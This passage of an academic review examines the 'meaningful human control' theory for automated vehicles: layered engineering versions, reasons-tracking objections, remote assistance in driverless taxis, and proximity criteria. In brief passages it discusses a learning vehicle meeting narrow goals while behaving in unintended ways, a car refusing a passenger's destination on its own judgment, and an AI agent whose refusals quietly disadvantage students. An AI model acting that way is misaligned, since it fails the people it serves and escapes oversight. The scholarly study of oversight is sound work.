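The human layer is the original scale with designers and policymakers added as agents. On the vehicle layer, the distal reasons are the operating limits and the legislation on vehicles, and the proximal reasons are the goals the control software optimises and the constraints it must respect. The components that act on them include the driving software, communication with other vehicles, driver assistance and the display. On the infrastructure layer, road design is a distal reason and traffic management centres are distal components, while traffic lights, signs and road markings are proximal components. Calvert and colleagues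 describe the reasons on the two new layers as derived from human reasons, which people have embedded in machines and roads.

Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) explain the same framework more simply for manufacturers, road authorities and regulators in *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper on the website of SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where Johnsen works. In one example, a car's sensors work badly in low light, so driving at dusk conflicts with the value of not hurting people. The manufacturer can write "only in sufficient daylight" into the operating limits, and the legislator can forbid use of the car outside them. In another example, double-parked vehicles block an automated car, which will not cross the solid line in the middle of the road. The traffic management centre gives it permission to cross on that one occasion.

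*Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024), a chapter in a research handbook, is the final version of the framework. It has the same diagrams, cases and conclusions as the 2023 text, so the preprint, the white paper and the chapter amount to one version of the scale.

### Two kinds of updating

The diagram of layers does not show change, so Calvert and colleagues add a second one showing who can improve control over a vehicle and how. They concentrate on two kinds of improvement. In "implicit proximal updating", the driver or the driving software learns from experience. After a near miss with a braking car, for example, either may start to leave a longer gap. In "explicit distal updating", someone outside the vehicle deliberately changes it or its driver, for example through a software update or a training course.

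Two other combinations are possible. A driver who switches on a speed limiter makes an explicit proximal update, and a road authority that changes the road for some other purpose and happens to improve control makes an implicit distal one. Calvert and colleagues leave these aside because vehicle designers cannot rely on them.

They also state an aim for the designers in symbols:

Reasons (driving software) → Reasons (human) + *b*

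The reasons embedded in the software should come as close as possible to human reasons, with a safety buffer *b* to cover any mismatch. The buffer could be extra time for handing over control, or a request that the driver confirm a manoeuvre. The plus sign does not mean numerical addition, since the framework does not express reasons as numbers.

Calvert and colleagues apply the diagram to three real cases. At the end of 2020, Tesla changed its software so that people could play video games on the central screen while the car was moving. Tesla said the games were for passengers, but nothing stopped a driver from playing while the automation drove. The US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2021, covering more than half a million cars, and within about a week Tesla had locked the games in moving cars. Also in 2021, Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television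 and internet programmes while moving, reported itself to NHTSA and recalled them. Both companies made explicit distal updates, but news of the problem reached the designers directly at Mercedes and through the media and the regulator at Tesla.

The second case is driver training. Calvert and colleagues cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which drivers who had only read a manual took almost ten times as long as specially trained drivers to give the road their full attention. A compulsory course would be an explicit distal update. General Motors has applied for a patent on a car that coaches its driver on the road while adapting to her, which would be implicit proximal updating of both the driver and the car.

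In the third case, the vehicle itself learns. Calvert and colleagues warn that engineers give such systems narrow, measurable goals, like detecting objects with a certain accuracy, and that a system can reach its goal and still behave in a way nobody wanted. They recommend a built-in check against a basic set of human reasons.

Only this last case is mainly about tracking. In the other two, the driver is distracted or does not understand the car, which Calvert and colleagues treat as a problem of tracing. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the scale to make tracking usable, but the engineers use proximity to organise the whole theory.

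The third case also shows a weakness in the idea of updating. Calvert and colleagues define both kinds of updating as improvements in meaningful human control, but implicit, proximal learning can also reduce control. The Tesla driver in 2016, for example, could have learned within minutes that touching the wheel would silence the warnings.

### A lower top speed

The white paper mentions a lower maximum speed as one way human reasons can reach the vehicle layer. For example, after an automated car has had several near misses with pedestrians after dark, its manufacturer might send out a software update that cuts its top speed on town streets at night from 50 to 30 kilometres per hour.

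The near misses are interactions between the car and its surroundings. The designers may learn of them directly, as at Mercedes, or through public pressure and a regulator, as at Tesla. The reason for acting is the value of not hurting people, which belongs to the human layer, at the distal end of the scale. The designers turn it into a speed cap, which belongs to the vehicle layer as a constraint on the control software, at the proximal end. If they believe that 35 kilometres per hour would be safe, the remaining 5 are the buffer. The infrastructure layer does not change, and the signs still show 50. But drivers stuck behind the car may overtake it in dangerous places, which the designers will have to account for in the next update.

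The update itself is explicit and distal. Other changes could have produced the same slowing down. The manufacturer could have put night driving outside the operating limits, or a legislator could have banned it, and both changes would sit at the distal end of the vehicle layer. The driver could have set a limiter, or the software could have learned to slow down in the dark. This list is useful to someone who has to fix the problem because it identifies several places to intervene and who could do so at each.

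Now suppose that the manufacturer lowered the speed to reduce battery wear and save money on warranty claims. The cap would occupy the same place on the vehicle layer, arrive by the same kind of update and slow the car by the same amount, so nothing on that layer would show whether it was there for the battery or for pedestrians. The reason would matter later, when the manufacturer fitted sensors that could see pedestrians in the dark. The car would then no longer need a cap meant to protect pedestrians, but one meant to protect the battery would stay. An analyst would have to go back to the human layer and ask the designers why they lowered the speed.

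### A framework for any machine

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) extends the approach beyond traffic. Calvert reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and derived nine principles. These principles include tracking, tracing, both kinds of updating, the need for backup systems, and the distinction between distal and proximal.

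The resulting diagram has three clusters, ordered by distance from the machine. The closest cluster contains the technology, its user and any remote supervisor. The middle cluster contains the designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the surroundings in which the machine operates. The most distant cluster contains government, regulators and society. For a medical system that suggests diagnoses, an analyst would place doctors, hospitals, suppliers and regulators in the clusters, decide which of them is accountable for a diagnosis, and specify when a doctor must approve it.

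This diagram leaves out the kinds of reasons that made up the original scale. Calvert says that tracing fits clearly into the framework, through the chain of people who can exert control, but acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture. The reasons will come from people at every distance, and someone has to define and validate them separately for each system.

Each of the three layers in the 2023 version spans the whole scale, whereas the 2025 version divides the scale itself into three consecutive clusters.

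| Version | Divisions | What sits at each, from distal to proximal | Designers | Operating limits | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert and colleagues, 2018 | Two classes | Drivers' plans; drivers' intentions | No place | No place | No place |
| Calvert and colleagues, 2021 | Three classes, if values and norms count as one | Values and norms; goals and plans; intentions | "External" distal agents | Part of vehicle design, but not on the scale | An external influence, through government and road authorities |
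| Calvert and colleagues, 2023, with the white paper and the 2024 chapter | Three layers, each running from distal to proximal | Humans: society, designers and policymakers, drivers and passengers. Vehicles: operating limits and legislation, then programmed constraints. Infrastructure: road design, then traffic lights and markings | Human layer, as distal agents | Vehicle layer, distal | Vehicle layer, distal |
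| Calvert, 2025 | Three clusters | Government, regulators and society; designers, user training and surroundings; technology, user and remote supervisor | Middle cluster | No separate place, though regulators set conditions of use | Outer cluster |

### Places and reasons

The best argument for the engineering versions is that places in the traffic system are much easier to find than reasons. An engineer can list the parts of a car and find out who can change each one. Values can't be inspected this way, and reasons have to be interpreted. People may disagree about reasons, conceal them as John did, or not know their own.

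A list of places also lets people check for gaps. In the white paper, Calvert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers, road authorities and regulators first write down the human reasons that matter and then look for each of them on the other layers. Some reasons will turn out to be too vague. Others will be explicit but missing from the law and the operating limits, or present in the law but not in any control system. This exercise would probably have caught one of the problems behind the 2016 crash. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to certain roads, but the software let the driver use it elsewhere.

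A drawback of defining proximity this way is that a component's place in the system can differ from the place of the reason behind it. A traffic light is a proximal component, but the reasons it serves belong to the authority that planned the junction, perhaps decades ago. When an operator in the traffic management centre, a distal component, lets a blocked car cross the solid line, her intention concerns a single manoeuvre in the next few seconds. On the original scale, that intention would be about as proximal as a driver's intention to steer. Ranking the reasons in these two examples by their components would therefore reverse their order.

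The engineers also use the word "agent" for anything that can act, including an automated vehicle, although Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had objected to treating people and software alike as controllers. Calvert and colleagues limit this problem by reserving tracing for humans. But their updating diagram shows the driver and the driving software as the two proximal agents, and someone who used it as the starting point for assessing tracking could easily end up checking whether the car follows its own software.

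Even a component's place on the scale is not entirely stable. The driving software is a proximal agent on the updating diagram, but the description of the layers puts it among the more distal components because its makers have programmed nearly all of it in advance. The white paper classes software updates as proximal learning in one paragraph and as distal intervention two paragraphs later. Calvert and colleagues accept that some of their placements are open to discussion, and they say that a component's exact location on the scale is "not critical" to its role. This may be true for their purposes, since a list of parts and of the people who can change them is useful in almost any order. The same admission would be much more serious for the original scale, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider only its order essential.

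## The objection that the scale ranks the wrong things

The engineering versions of the scale replaced reasons with places in the traffic system. Herman Veluwenkamp, a Delft philosopher, argued in 2022 that the original scale had not ranked reasons either, because intentions, plans, goals, norms and values are "strictly speaking" not reasons. On his view, a driver's intention to steer right is connected to a reason but is not itself one.

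The Delft researchers had explained how they used the word "reason". In the platooning paper, for instance, Calvert and colleagues said they would call anything a reason if it can motivate and explain human behaviour. Veluwenkamp thinks the word still matters because designers have to know what to make a system respond to. People sometimes form intentions that do not serve their goals, or make plans that go against the reasons they have. When a plan goes against a reason, a car that follows the plan will behave differently from one that follows the reason.

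### Alida's umbrella

A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts, while a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of acting. Veluwenkamp follows the common view that motivating reasons are mental states, such as a belief paired with a desire, and normative reasons are facts. For example, the fact that a man's grandmother is ill is a reason for him to visit her in hospital, even if he doesn't know she is ill. When all goes well, a person's motivating reason corresponds to a normative one, as when someone plays padel because she correctly believes it is healthy.

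A person's motivating reasons do not always match their normative reasons. In Veluwenkamp's main example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. That is her motivating reason. If the day stays dry, nothing about the weather counts in favour of taking the umbrella, so she has no corresponding normative reason.

Alida's mistake is about the weather, but people can also be wrong about what counts as a reason. Veluwenkamp's example is Alida failing to see that rain is a reason to take an umbrella, which is odd because she would then presumably leave it at home. A clearer case would be Alida taking the umbrella because her horoscope told her to, since she would be right about what the horoscope said but wrong to treat it as a reason.

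The same thing can happen in a car. Suppose a driver wants to take the next exit because she believes it leads to the station, but the station is at the exit after that. A car that tracks her motivating reason takes the next exit, while one that tracks her normative reason stays on the motorway, or at least alerts her to the mistake.

### Both kinds at every level

One of the researchers whose work Veluwenkamp criticises suggested to him that proximal reasons might be the motivating ones and distal reasons the normative ones. This reading fits the original diagram, which has intentions at one end and norms at the other. Veluwenkamp replies that the two distinctions sometimes match, but only because both kinds of reason occur at every level. The driver who steers right to leave the motorway so that she can rest and do well in her job can illustrate this.

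| | Her motivating reason | The matching normative reason | A case where it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal | She wants to leave the motorway and believes that steering right will do it | The exit is on the right, and it is open | Roadworks have closed the exit |
| Distal | She wants to do well at work and believes that an early night will help | Rest will improve her work tomorrow | Tomorrow is a public holiday |

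A reason can be distal, meaning far from the behaviour, without being a good reason. For example, a plan for revenge can be months old and contain dozens of smaller intentions, which would put it well towards the distal end of the scale.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) also treats the two distinctions as independent. Its running example is an AI agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent declines meetings one at a time, always on sensible grounds, such as a slot that is already full. Over the week the refusals fall disproportionately on her students, because students tend to ask at short notice. Her commitment to supervising them counts against this pattern. But no single refusal brought the pattern to her attention, so she never formed an intention about it, and an agent that tracked only her intentions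 would have no reason to correct it.

### The addict

Veluwenkamp then argues that tracking must concern normative reasons. The tracking condition gets much of its appeal from theories of individual responsibility, especially Fischer and Ravizza's, so he asks what responding to reasons must mean in those theories.

He considers a drug addict whose desires are irresistible. She has good reasons to stop, since she would have a better life and more friends, but she cannot act on them. She does have motivating reasons, because her desire for a high and her belief that the drug will give her one together cause her to take it. Even a person under hypnosis acts on motivating reasons in this sense. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would be in control of what she does, but the theories are meant to explain why she is not. The theories must therefore be about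 normative reasons, and so must a theory of meaningful human control that relies on them.

Accepting this objection would mean changing some of the wording in the literature. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a controlled system as one that varies with human patterns of moral reasoning. Veluwenkamp objects to a similar phrase in Steven Umbrello's work on smart homes, arguing that a person's reasoning matches her reasons only if she reasons well. He still finds the scale useful, provided that engineers fill it with proximal and distal normative reasons.

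The normative version of the scale gives a different diagnosis of the 2016 Tesla crash. For Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, the car's only failure was that it did not track the driver's distal plan. But a lorry across the road is a strong reason to brake at that moment. On the normative version, the car therefore failed to track a proximal reason too, although the driver never formed an intention to brake. This is arguably the better diagnosis, because it doesn't require reconstructing the driver's wishes.

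Veluwenkamp does not say how to order facts by proximity. The original scale measured proximity partly by time, and an analyst can compare the moment an intention begins with the moment of the turn. But the fact that an exit is on the right may have been true for forty years. Baum and colleagues offer a partial answer by distinguishing proximal from distal reasons according to the scope and timeframe of the action a reason bears on. For example, a closed exit is more proximal than the need for sleep because it bears on one turn rather than the whole evening.

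The addict's case shows what a responsible person must be able to respond to, which is not quite the same as what a machine must respond to. An ordinary car responds to its driver's inputs but not to good reasons, yet we hold the driver responsible because she can see those reasons and act on them. The tracking condition applies to the whole sociotechnical system, so the driver can supply the responsiveness that the car lacks. Veluwenkamp's conclusion gets harder to resist as the car takes over more of the driving, because there may then be no person watching the road.

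Reason internalists, such as Bernard Williams, would object at an earlier step in the argument. They hold that a fact is a reason for someone only if it is suitably connected to her motivations, which narrows the gap between normative and motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp answers that several internalists appeal to the motivations a person would have under ideal conditions, so on their view it would still be a mistake to design a car around the motivations she actually has. An internalist could also accept that a thoroughly bad person has no reason to be moral. Veluwenkamp concedes that, in that case, his paper has only brought to light an assumption about reasons that the theory of meaningful human control makes.

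### Reasons without owners

If tracking does concern normative reasons, there is a further problem about whose reasons they are. It depends on Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. A reason is agent-relative if a full statement of it has to refer back to the person who has it. If a man should visit a woman because she is his mother, the reason is agent-relative. If he should visit her because it would produce a certain amount of happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and visiting a stranger who would enjoy it as much would do equally well.

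Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Many deontologists disagree. They hold that each of us has a reason not to steal, even when our restraint would lead others to steal more, and this reason is about what we ourselves do.

Veluwenkamp argues from three premises that the theory of meaningful human control, as its supporters first defended it, is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

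Veluwenkamp starts from the premise that an account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm. He bases this on the worry that led people to demand such control. Robert Sparrow had argued that a just war requires someone we can hold responsible for its deaths, and that with autonomous weapons no candidate seems suitable. Veluwenkamp distinguishes whether anyone is responsible from whether we can know who is. Suppose an account said that a weapon is under meaningful human control if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. That is an admirable aim, but the account would give us no way to find the person to hold responsible after an unjust killing.

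He then needs the premise that tracking plays an important part in identifying that person, and he quotes the theory's supporters to back it up. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying the bearers of reasons shows which agents are in control of a system, and to what extent. Calvert and colleagues had written that drivers in a platoon are fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds to their intentions. He admits that the idea is attractive because it connects a person to a machine's action without requiring her to have directly caused it.

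The remaining premise is that tracking cannot play this part if all reasons are agent-neutral. Suppose an automated car has an operator and a designer. To find out whose reasons the car tracks, we would have to compare its behaviour with a list of the operator's reasons and a list of the designer's. If classical utilitarianism is true, the two lists are the same, because any reason for the operator is also a reason for the designer.

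This matters for the proximity scale because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio pair reasons with the people who typically hold them. The pairing makes sense as long as the scale contains intentions and plans, since a driver's intention is hers by definition. If the scale contains agent-neutral facts, the reasons may keep their order, but they can no longer be matched to particular agents. A pedestrian's safety, for example, is a reason for the driver, the manufacturer and the minister of transport alike, so a designer can't find out who controls the car by asking whose reason it is.

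Together, these arguments create a difficulty for the scale. It has to use normative reasons to describe the kind of control that matters in theories of responsibility, but it also has to use reasons that belong to particular agents to identify who is in control.

The caption of the original figure suggests one way to soften this objection. It calls the agents "typical endorsers" of certain kinds of reasons, and people can endorse the same reason to different degrees. Ministers probably think more about road deaths in general, and drivers more about the car in front. But endorsement is psychological, so if it determined who was in control, the scale would again depend on motivating reasons.

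People who share a reason may also differ in what they can do about it. The pedestrian gives the driver a reason to brake and the designer a reason to improve the sensors. The engineering versions sort people by what each can change, and agent-neutrality does not undermine that sorting. But sorting people by ability is closer to tracing than to tracking.

### Four ways out

Veluwenkamp sees three options for defenders of the theory. One option is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. He thinks this has a drawback, because many ethical theories are forms of consequentialism, and many people who are not philosophers also accept some form of it. A standard for designing cars would then depend on one side being right in a long-standing dispute about ethics.

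Defenders could also say openly that tracking concerns motivating reasons. Those always belong to somebody, so the difficulty about ownership would disappear. But the account would then lose its support from theories of individual responsibility, and its defenders would need another justification for thinking that this sort of tracking amounts to control.

He prefers to stop using tracking to assign responsibility. An automated system should respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts in its environment, whoever the reasons belong to, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible. The scale would still serve as an ordered list of what a car ought to respond to, but it would no longer include agents. This seems the cleanest of the three options, though it relies heavily on tracing, a condition that a single well-informed person can satisfy. The scale would also no longer link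 a reason to somebody who holds it.

Baum and colleagues have since proposed a fourth option that would restore the link. In their example, the head of the research group has reasons because of her roles. The rule against circulating unpublished work binds her as a member of her institution, and the duty to mentor binds her as the supervisor of these students. She writes these considerations into a "normative agenda", a document that sets the terms on which the AI agent acts. Even if the ultimate grounds for confidentiality are agent-neutral, they enter the agenda through her role, so the AI agent tracks her reasons. Baum and colleagues admit that this restricts the theory to cases where someone has such a role.

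In traffic, drivers, manufacturers and road authorities all have duties that come with their positions, so a scale that paired levels with roles might work better than one that paired them with typical endorsers. A committed utilitarian would not be satisfied, because on her view the role explains how a reason got into the document but not whose reason it is. Also, unlike the secretary agent, a car has no single principal who writes its agenda, and the pedestrian in front of it has not delegated anything to it.

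### A drive to the casino

In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), Atay Kozlovski mainly argues that reasons often fail to single out one best option. The paper also tests the idea of tracking only normative reasons by imagining two bad instructions to an automated car. In the first case, a passenger wants the car to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. A car that disregarded his motives and considered only good reasons would refuse, which seems entirely sensible. In the second, a gambling addict tells the car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The same car would presumably refuse again, because this is a terrible decision. Kozlovski thinks refusal appears wrong in this case, and concludes that designers need some way of telling the two cases apart.

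Veluwenkamp could reply that a normative reason is any fact that counts in favour of an action, and that an adult's choice of destination plausibly counts in favour of taking him there. The man with the grudge has also made a choice, but the neighbour's flowers count against it. Both verdicts could then rest on normative reasons, with the passenger's wish as one relevant fact among several.

The reply would be stronger if the gambler were not an addict. If he cannot resist, he is in the same condition as the addict in Veluwenkamp's own argument, and it is less obvious that his choice deserves the usual respect. The car would need information about his addiction, his bank account and his child to settle the matter. Most of us would rather it did not have that information, even if it would sometimes lead to the right answer.

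In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Siebert and colleagues propose a "moral operational design domain" so that the car would not have to make this kind of judgement. It would add explicit moral boundaries to the car's ordinary operating limits, and so restrict the reasons the system has to consider. In Kozlovski's examples, the domain could forbid driving on lawns or away from designated roads, except in an emergency, so the car would avoid the flower bed. It could also exclude any assessment of why a passenger wants to reach a destination, so the car would drive to the casino.

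Kozlovski presents this as a supplement to Veluwenkamp's position, and that seems right. The boundary restricts which normative reasons the car weighs, and the people who draw it need normative reasons for where they put it, such as the value of privacy. The boundary will be too crude for some cases. A car that never considers why someone wants to reach an address would take a violent man to the house of the partner who left him. And if manufacturers draw the boundary, they set their own standard, as they can with ordinary operating limits.

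### What the scale's authors wrote afterwards

Veluwenkamp thanked Santoni de Sio for comments on an early draft, so at least one of the scale's two authors knew of the objection before it was published. Both of the scale's authors co-wrote two further papers on the theory, which were accepted by journals in May and June 2022, a few months before Veluwenkamp's paper appeared. Neither is a reply to him, but both explain what counts as a reason.

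Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, say that a reason can be anything that motivates or explains an action, including desires and shared values. They focus mostly on reasons with a moral side, because these let us evaluate people's conduct and hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and colleagues use "(moral) reasons" for all the intentions, goals and plans that an agent entertains. Both definitions cover what people have in mind, whether or not it is a good reason for doing anything. Counting only morally significant reasons would still include bad ones, such as a plan for revenge.

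The two papers differ slightly on responsibility. Mecacci and colleagues hold that an engineer or a policymaker may be partly responsible for a car's actions if the car tracks their reasons. Veluwenkamp wants to give up this premise. Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave open whether the people whose reasons a system tracks are the same people who satisfy the tracing condition. Their position is compatible with Veluwenkamp's preferred solution, but they do not adopt it, because they still count both conditions when they consider how suitable someone is to bear responsibility.

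Mecacci and colleagues also use "reasons" in its normative sense when they discuss when a human driver may break a traffic rule, for example by swerving over a solid line to avoid a collision. The driver must be avoiding a substantial risk that no reasonable legal manoeuvre would avoid, the violation must be no more serious than necessary, and she must be able to explain herself to the authorities afterwards. They write that "the availability of sufficient reasons" to break the rule may justify her. A sincere belief in a danger that did not exist would not obviously meet that standard. In this passage they also credit human drivers with the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza described, much as Veluwenkamp says a theory of control should.

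In their original tracking condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already asked for a system that responds both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. If normative reasons are facts, many of those relevant facts are themselves moral reasons. Listing the two separately suggests that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought of reasons as something people hold.

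Kozlovski defends the broad usage as a placeholder that keeps the theory flexible, since preferences may matter most in one design and norms in another. Kozlovski's example is a car that follows its passenger's choice of destination but ignores his goal of causing a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane. The passenger has both goals, so something other than his motivation must explain why the car should serve only one of them, which is very close to Veluwenkamp's point.

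Engineers at Delft have kept the broad usage too. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, describes human reasons in terms of the motivations underlying the behaviour people expect from a vehicle. The dissertation sorts them into normative, strategic, tactical and operational considerations, adding a normative layer to Michon's three driving tasks. "Normative" is harmless as a label for laws and social norms. But a reader who took the word in the philosophers' sense would conclude that only the considerations in that layer can be good reasons, when a cyclist wobbling into the lane is as good a reason to brake as any law.

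## What separates the levels, and whether they form one order

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider the order of reasons the only essential part of the proximity scale, so they need an account of what makes one reason more proximal than another. They and their colleagues have offered several criteria. These usually give the same order in their examples, where the reasons mostly belong to one driver on one journey, but they often conflict when the reasons belong to different people.

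### The criteria for proximity

The levels are most often distinguished by closeness in time to the behaviour. In their paper on mixed traffic, Mecacci and colleagues add that distal reasons tend to influence and explain behaviour over a longer period. But how long a reason stays in force is a separate question from how recently it arose. For example, a passenger who has just had a fright may decide never to use the motorway again, and that decision could affect her journeys for years.

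Simplicity is the other main criterion in the original paper. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call distal reasons both more complex and more encompassing, but a reason can be encompassing without being complex. For example, a speed limit covers everyone on the road, yet it is a single number and contains no simpler reasons.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also say that the scale shows how general a reason is. Mecacci and colleagues explain generality by the number of ways a system could act on the reason, and write that more distal reasons allow "a wider range of different courses of action". Someone who wants to get home leaves the car free to choose the route, while someone who wants to go home along the coast does not. Mecacci and colleagues conclude that a distal reason gives the car more autonomy without necessarily reducing the person's control.

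Because causal influence is often very weak, Mecacci and colleagues hold that a reason's influence also depends on how directly it explains the behaviour and makes it understandable. A designer, for example, may meet the conditions for control over a car rather well and still have only a loose causal connection to any particular turn it makes. Mecacci and colleagues judge directness by complexity and time frame, so it partly repeats their other criteria. In ordinary use, directness depends on the question. "Why did the car turn?" and "Why did it turn so slowly?" may have different direct answers, even though both are about the same movement.

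The claim that complex reasons act only through more proximal ones adds another criterion. Each reason has its own age and complexity, so an analyst can assess reasons separately and then compare them. To find out whether one reason acts through another, she has to examine how the two are connected, and they may not be.

The type of agent is also a criterion, since the papers pair reasons with the people who typically hold them. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that distal agents are further away in space as well as in time. Mecacci and colleagues describe proximal agents as the people who affect the system's behaviour more directly and are more directly affected by it. A person may meet only one of these conditions. For example, a car's behaviour can directly affect a child on a zebra crossing even if the car has not detected her and she has no influence on it.

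Mecacci and colleagues describe proximity as an "abstract, and fairly normative, unit of measurement" that is supposed to help identify who controls a system and how involved and responsible they are. This could be circular. Analysts would use proximity to find out who is responsible, but if the unit is partly normative, they might need a view about who should be responsible before they could say how proximal anyone's reasons were. Mecacci and colleagues do not explain how much of the unit is normative. They may mean only that people have to make some choices when they apply it.

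Their zebra crossing example includes one such choice. They put pedestrians and other vulnerable road users on the lowest level, then the people in the vehicles, then the vehicles' designers, and the local road authority at the top. They admit that these classes are somewhat arbitrary. They also say that pedestrians and drivers are about equally proximal, and that they made a normative decision to separate the two to promote the interests of the people most at risk. They state this decision openly and it is easy to defend, but it means that the order of the levels in their diagram is not always an order of proximity.

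### What a remote assistant does

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not test their criteria by applying each one separately to the same set of reasons. A driverless taxi at a blocked junction would suit such a test, because several people who have never met may influence what it does next. One of them is a remote assistant, a role the original scale does not include.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the job of the assistants who support the American company's driverless taxis. When a car needs help, it sends a specific request, and an assistant replies with advice that the driving system can use or reject. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Blocked roads are a typical reason for a request. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) gives an unusual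 road closure as an example of when one of Aurora's driverless lorries would benefit from human judgement.

A remote assistant's job covers several kinds of influence, one of which is supplying facts. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, as state law requires. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

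In another case, the NTSB reports that a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica and a remote assistant later gave it directions to move to the kerb. That is much closer to an instruction. Waymo lets only a specialised team in the United States move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a comparison of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla's remote assistants can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. An assistant who steers a car has intentions about single movements of the wheel, while one who answers a question about a bus may have no intention about the car's movements. Knowing that someone is a remote assistant is therefore not enough to determine how proximal their reasons are.

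### A taxi at a blocked junction

Suppose a burst water main has closed a junction near a railway station. A driverless taxi is standing at the barriers with one passenger, who has a train to catch. She decides to walk the rest of the way and presses a button to request that the taxi pull over. The taxi cannot detect whether a strip of road behind some traffic cones is open, so it sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and tells it to stop there. The taxi moves forward slowly, pulls in behind the cones and brakes.

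At least six reasons bear on this manoeuvre. The assistant gave his instruction a few seconds ago, the passenger formed her wish to stop a minute ago, and she has planned since this morning to catch the train. The town council lowered the speed limit last spring. Three years ago, the taxi's designers set its braking threshold, the distance from an obstacle at which it has to brake. The national legislature adopted the aim of safer roads twenty years ago, and the council's speed limit is one measure that serves it.

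The case is invented, and the rankings in the table come from no published source. The number 1 marks the most proximal reason, and an equals sign marks a tie. "Directness" ranks the reasons by how directly they explain why the taxi pulled in. "Steps" ranks them by how many of the other five reasons lie between each one and the manoeuvre. The passenger's wish took effect through the assistant's instruction, her plan through her wish, and the legislature's aim through the speed limit. "Agent" groups the passenger with the assistant, as Calvert's 2025 framework groups users with remote supervisors, and the council with the legislature.

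| Reason | Time | Simplicity | Directness | Steps | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's instruction to stop behind the cones | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1= | 1= |
| Passenger's wish to stop | 2 | 1= | 1 | 4= | 1= |
| Passenger's plan to catch her train | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1= |
| Council's speed limit | 4 | 1= | 5 | 1= | 5= |
| Designers' braking threshold | 5 | 1= | 4 | 1= | 4 |
| Legislature's aim of safer roads | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4= | 5= |

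The braking threshold shows the conflict. By time, it is more distal than every other reason except the legislature's aim. But it is as simple as a reason can be, and it takes effect as soon as the taxi gets close to an obstacle, without passing through anyone else's reasons.

The passenger's plan poses a different problem. It is fairly proximal in time, but by number of steps it is the most distal reason, further from the manoeuvre than a national policy from twenty years ago. This is because the taxi needed help to find a place to stop. If it had found one by itself, her plan and the legislature's aim would each have been one step away.

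The six reasons form fifteen pairs, and the criteria order only six of them consistently, meaning that no criterion reverses the order given by another. In each of these six pairs, the more distal reason is either the passenger's plan or the legislature's aim. The criteria therefore consistently rank each of these two as more distal than some of the other four reasons, but they do not settle which of the two is more distal or how any pair among the other four should be ordered.

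Some of the rankings are open to dispute. Someone might rank a speed limit's complexity just below that of the legislature's aim, because the limit coordinates the intentions of everyone on the road. That would remove only one of the nine conflicts, the one between the limit and the assistant's instruction. The ranking for directness also depends on the question. If we ask why the taxi braked exactly where it did, the braking threshold may be the most direct answer.

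Adding distance in space would worsen the problem, because it would rank one of the quickest influences on a Waymo taxi among the most distal. The Star reports that two of Waymo's four assistance centres are in the Philippines. An assistant there would be much further from an American taxi than the council that set the speed limit, yet Waymo puts the typical one-way delay for its foreign centres at about a quarter of a second.

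The school bus case also complicates the count of steps, because it shows that the same law can act directly at one moment and through a nearby person the next. When the car first stopped for the bus, the Texas law affected it through software, with no human involved at the scene or remotely. About a minute later, the car's compliance depended on what one assistant believed about the bus.

### Total and partial orders

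A mathematical distinction between two kinds of order helps to explain these results. In a total order, one of any two different items always ranks above the other, just as one of any two different whole numbers is always larger.

A partial order is less strict because it can leave some pairs unordered. It still must not contain loops, and if A comes before B and B comes before C, then A must come before C. The relation "is an ancestor of" is an example. A woman comes before her daughter and her granddaughter, but two sisters are unordered because neither is the other's ancestor.

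Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not discuss this distinction, but their best examples depend on a relation of the second kind. When a driver steers right to leave the motorway, and leaves the motorway to get home, each action is a step towards the next. The relation "is a step towards" orders all the reasons in one such plan, but it does not order even all of one person's reasons. If the driver also wants to listen to the news on the way, neither hearing the news nor getting home is a step towards the other.

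The relation can connect different people when one of them acts for another. In the taxi, the assistant's instruction is a step towards what the passenger wants, because he is responding to her request. Her wish to stop is a step towards catching the train. The council's speed limit is a step towards safer roads, but nothing in the passenger's plan is a step towards that limit, and the council did not set it to help her catch a train. The braking threshold is not connected to any of these, unless the designers chose it to make roads safer.

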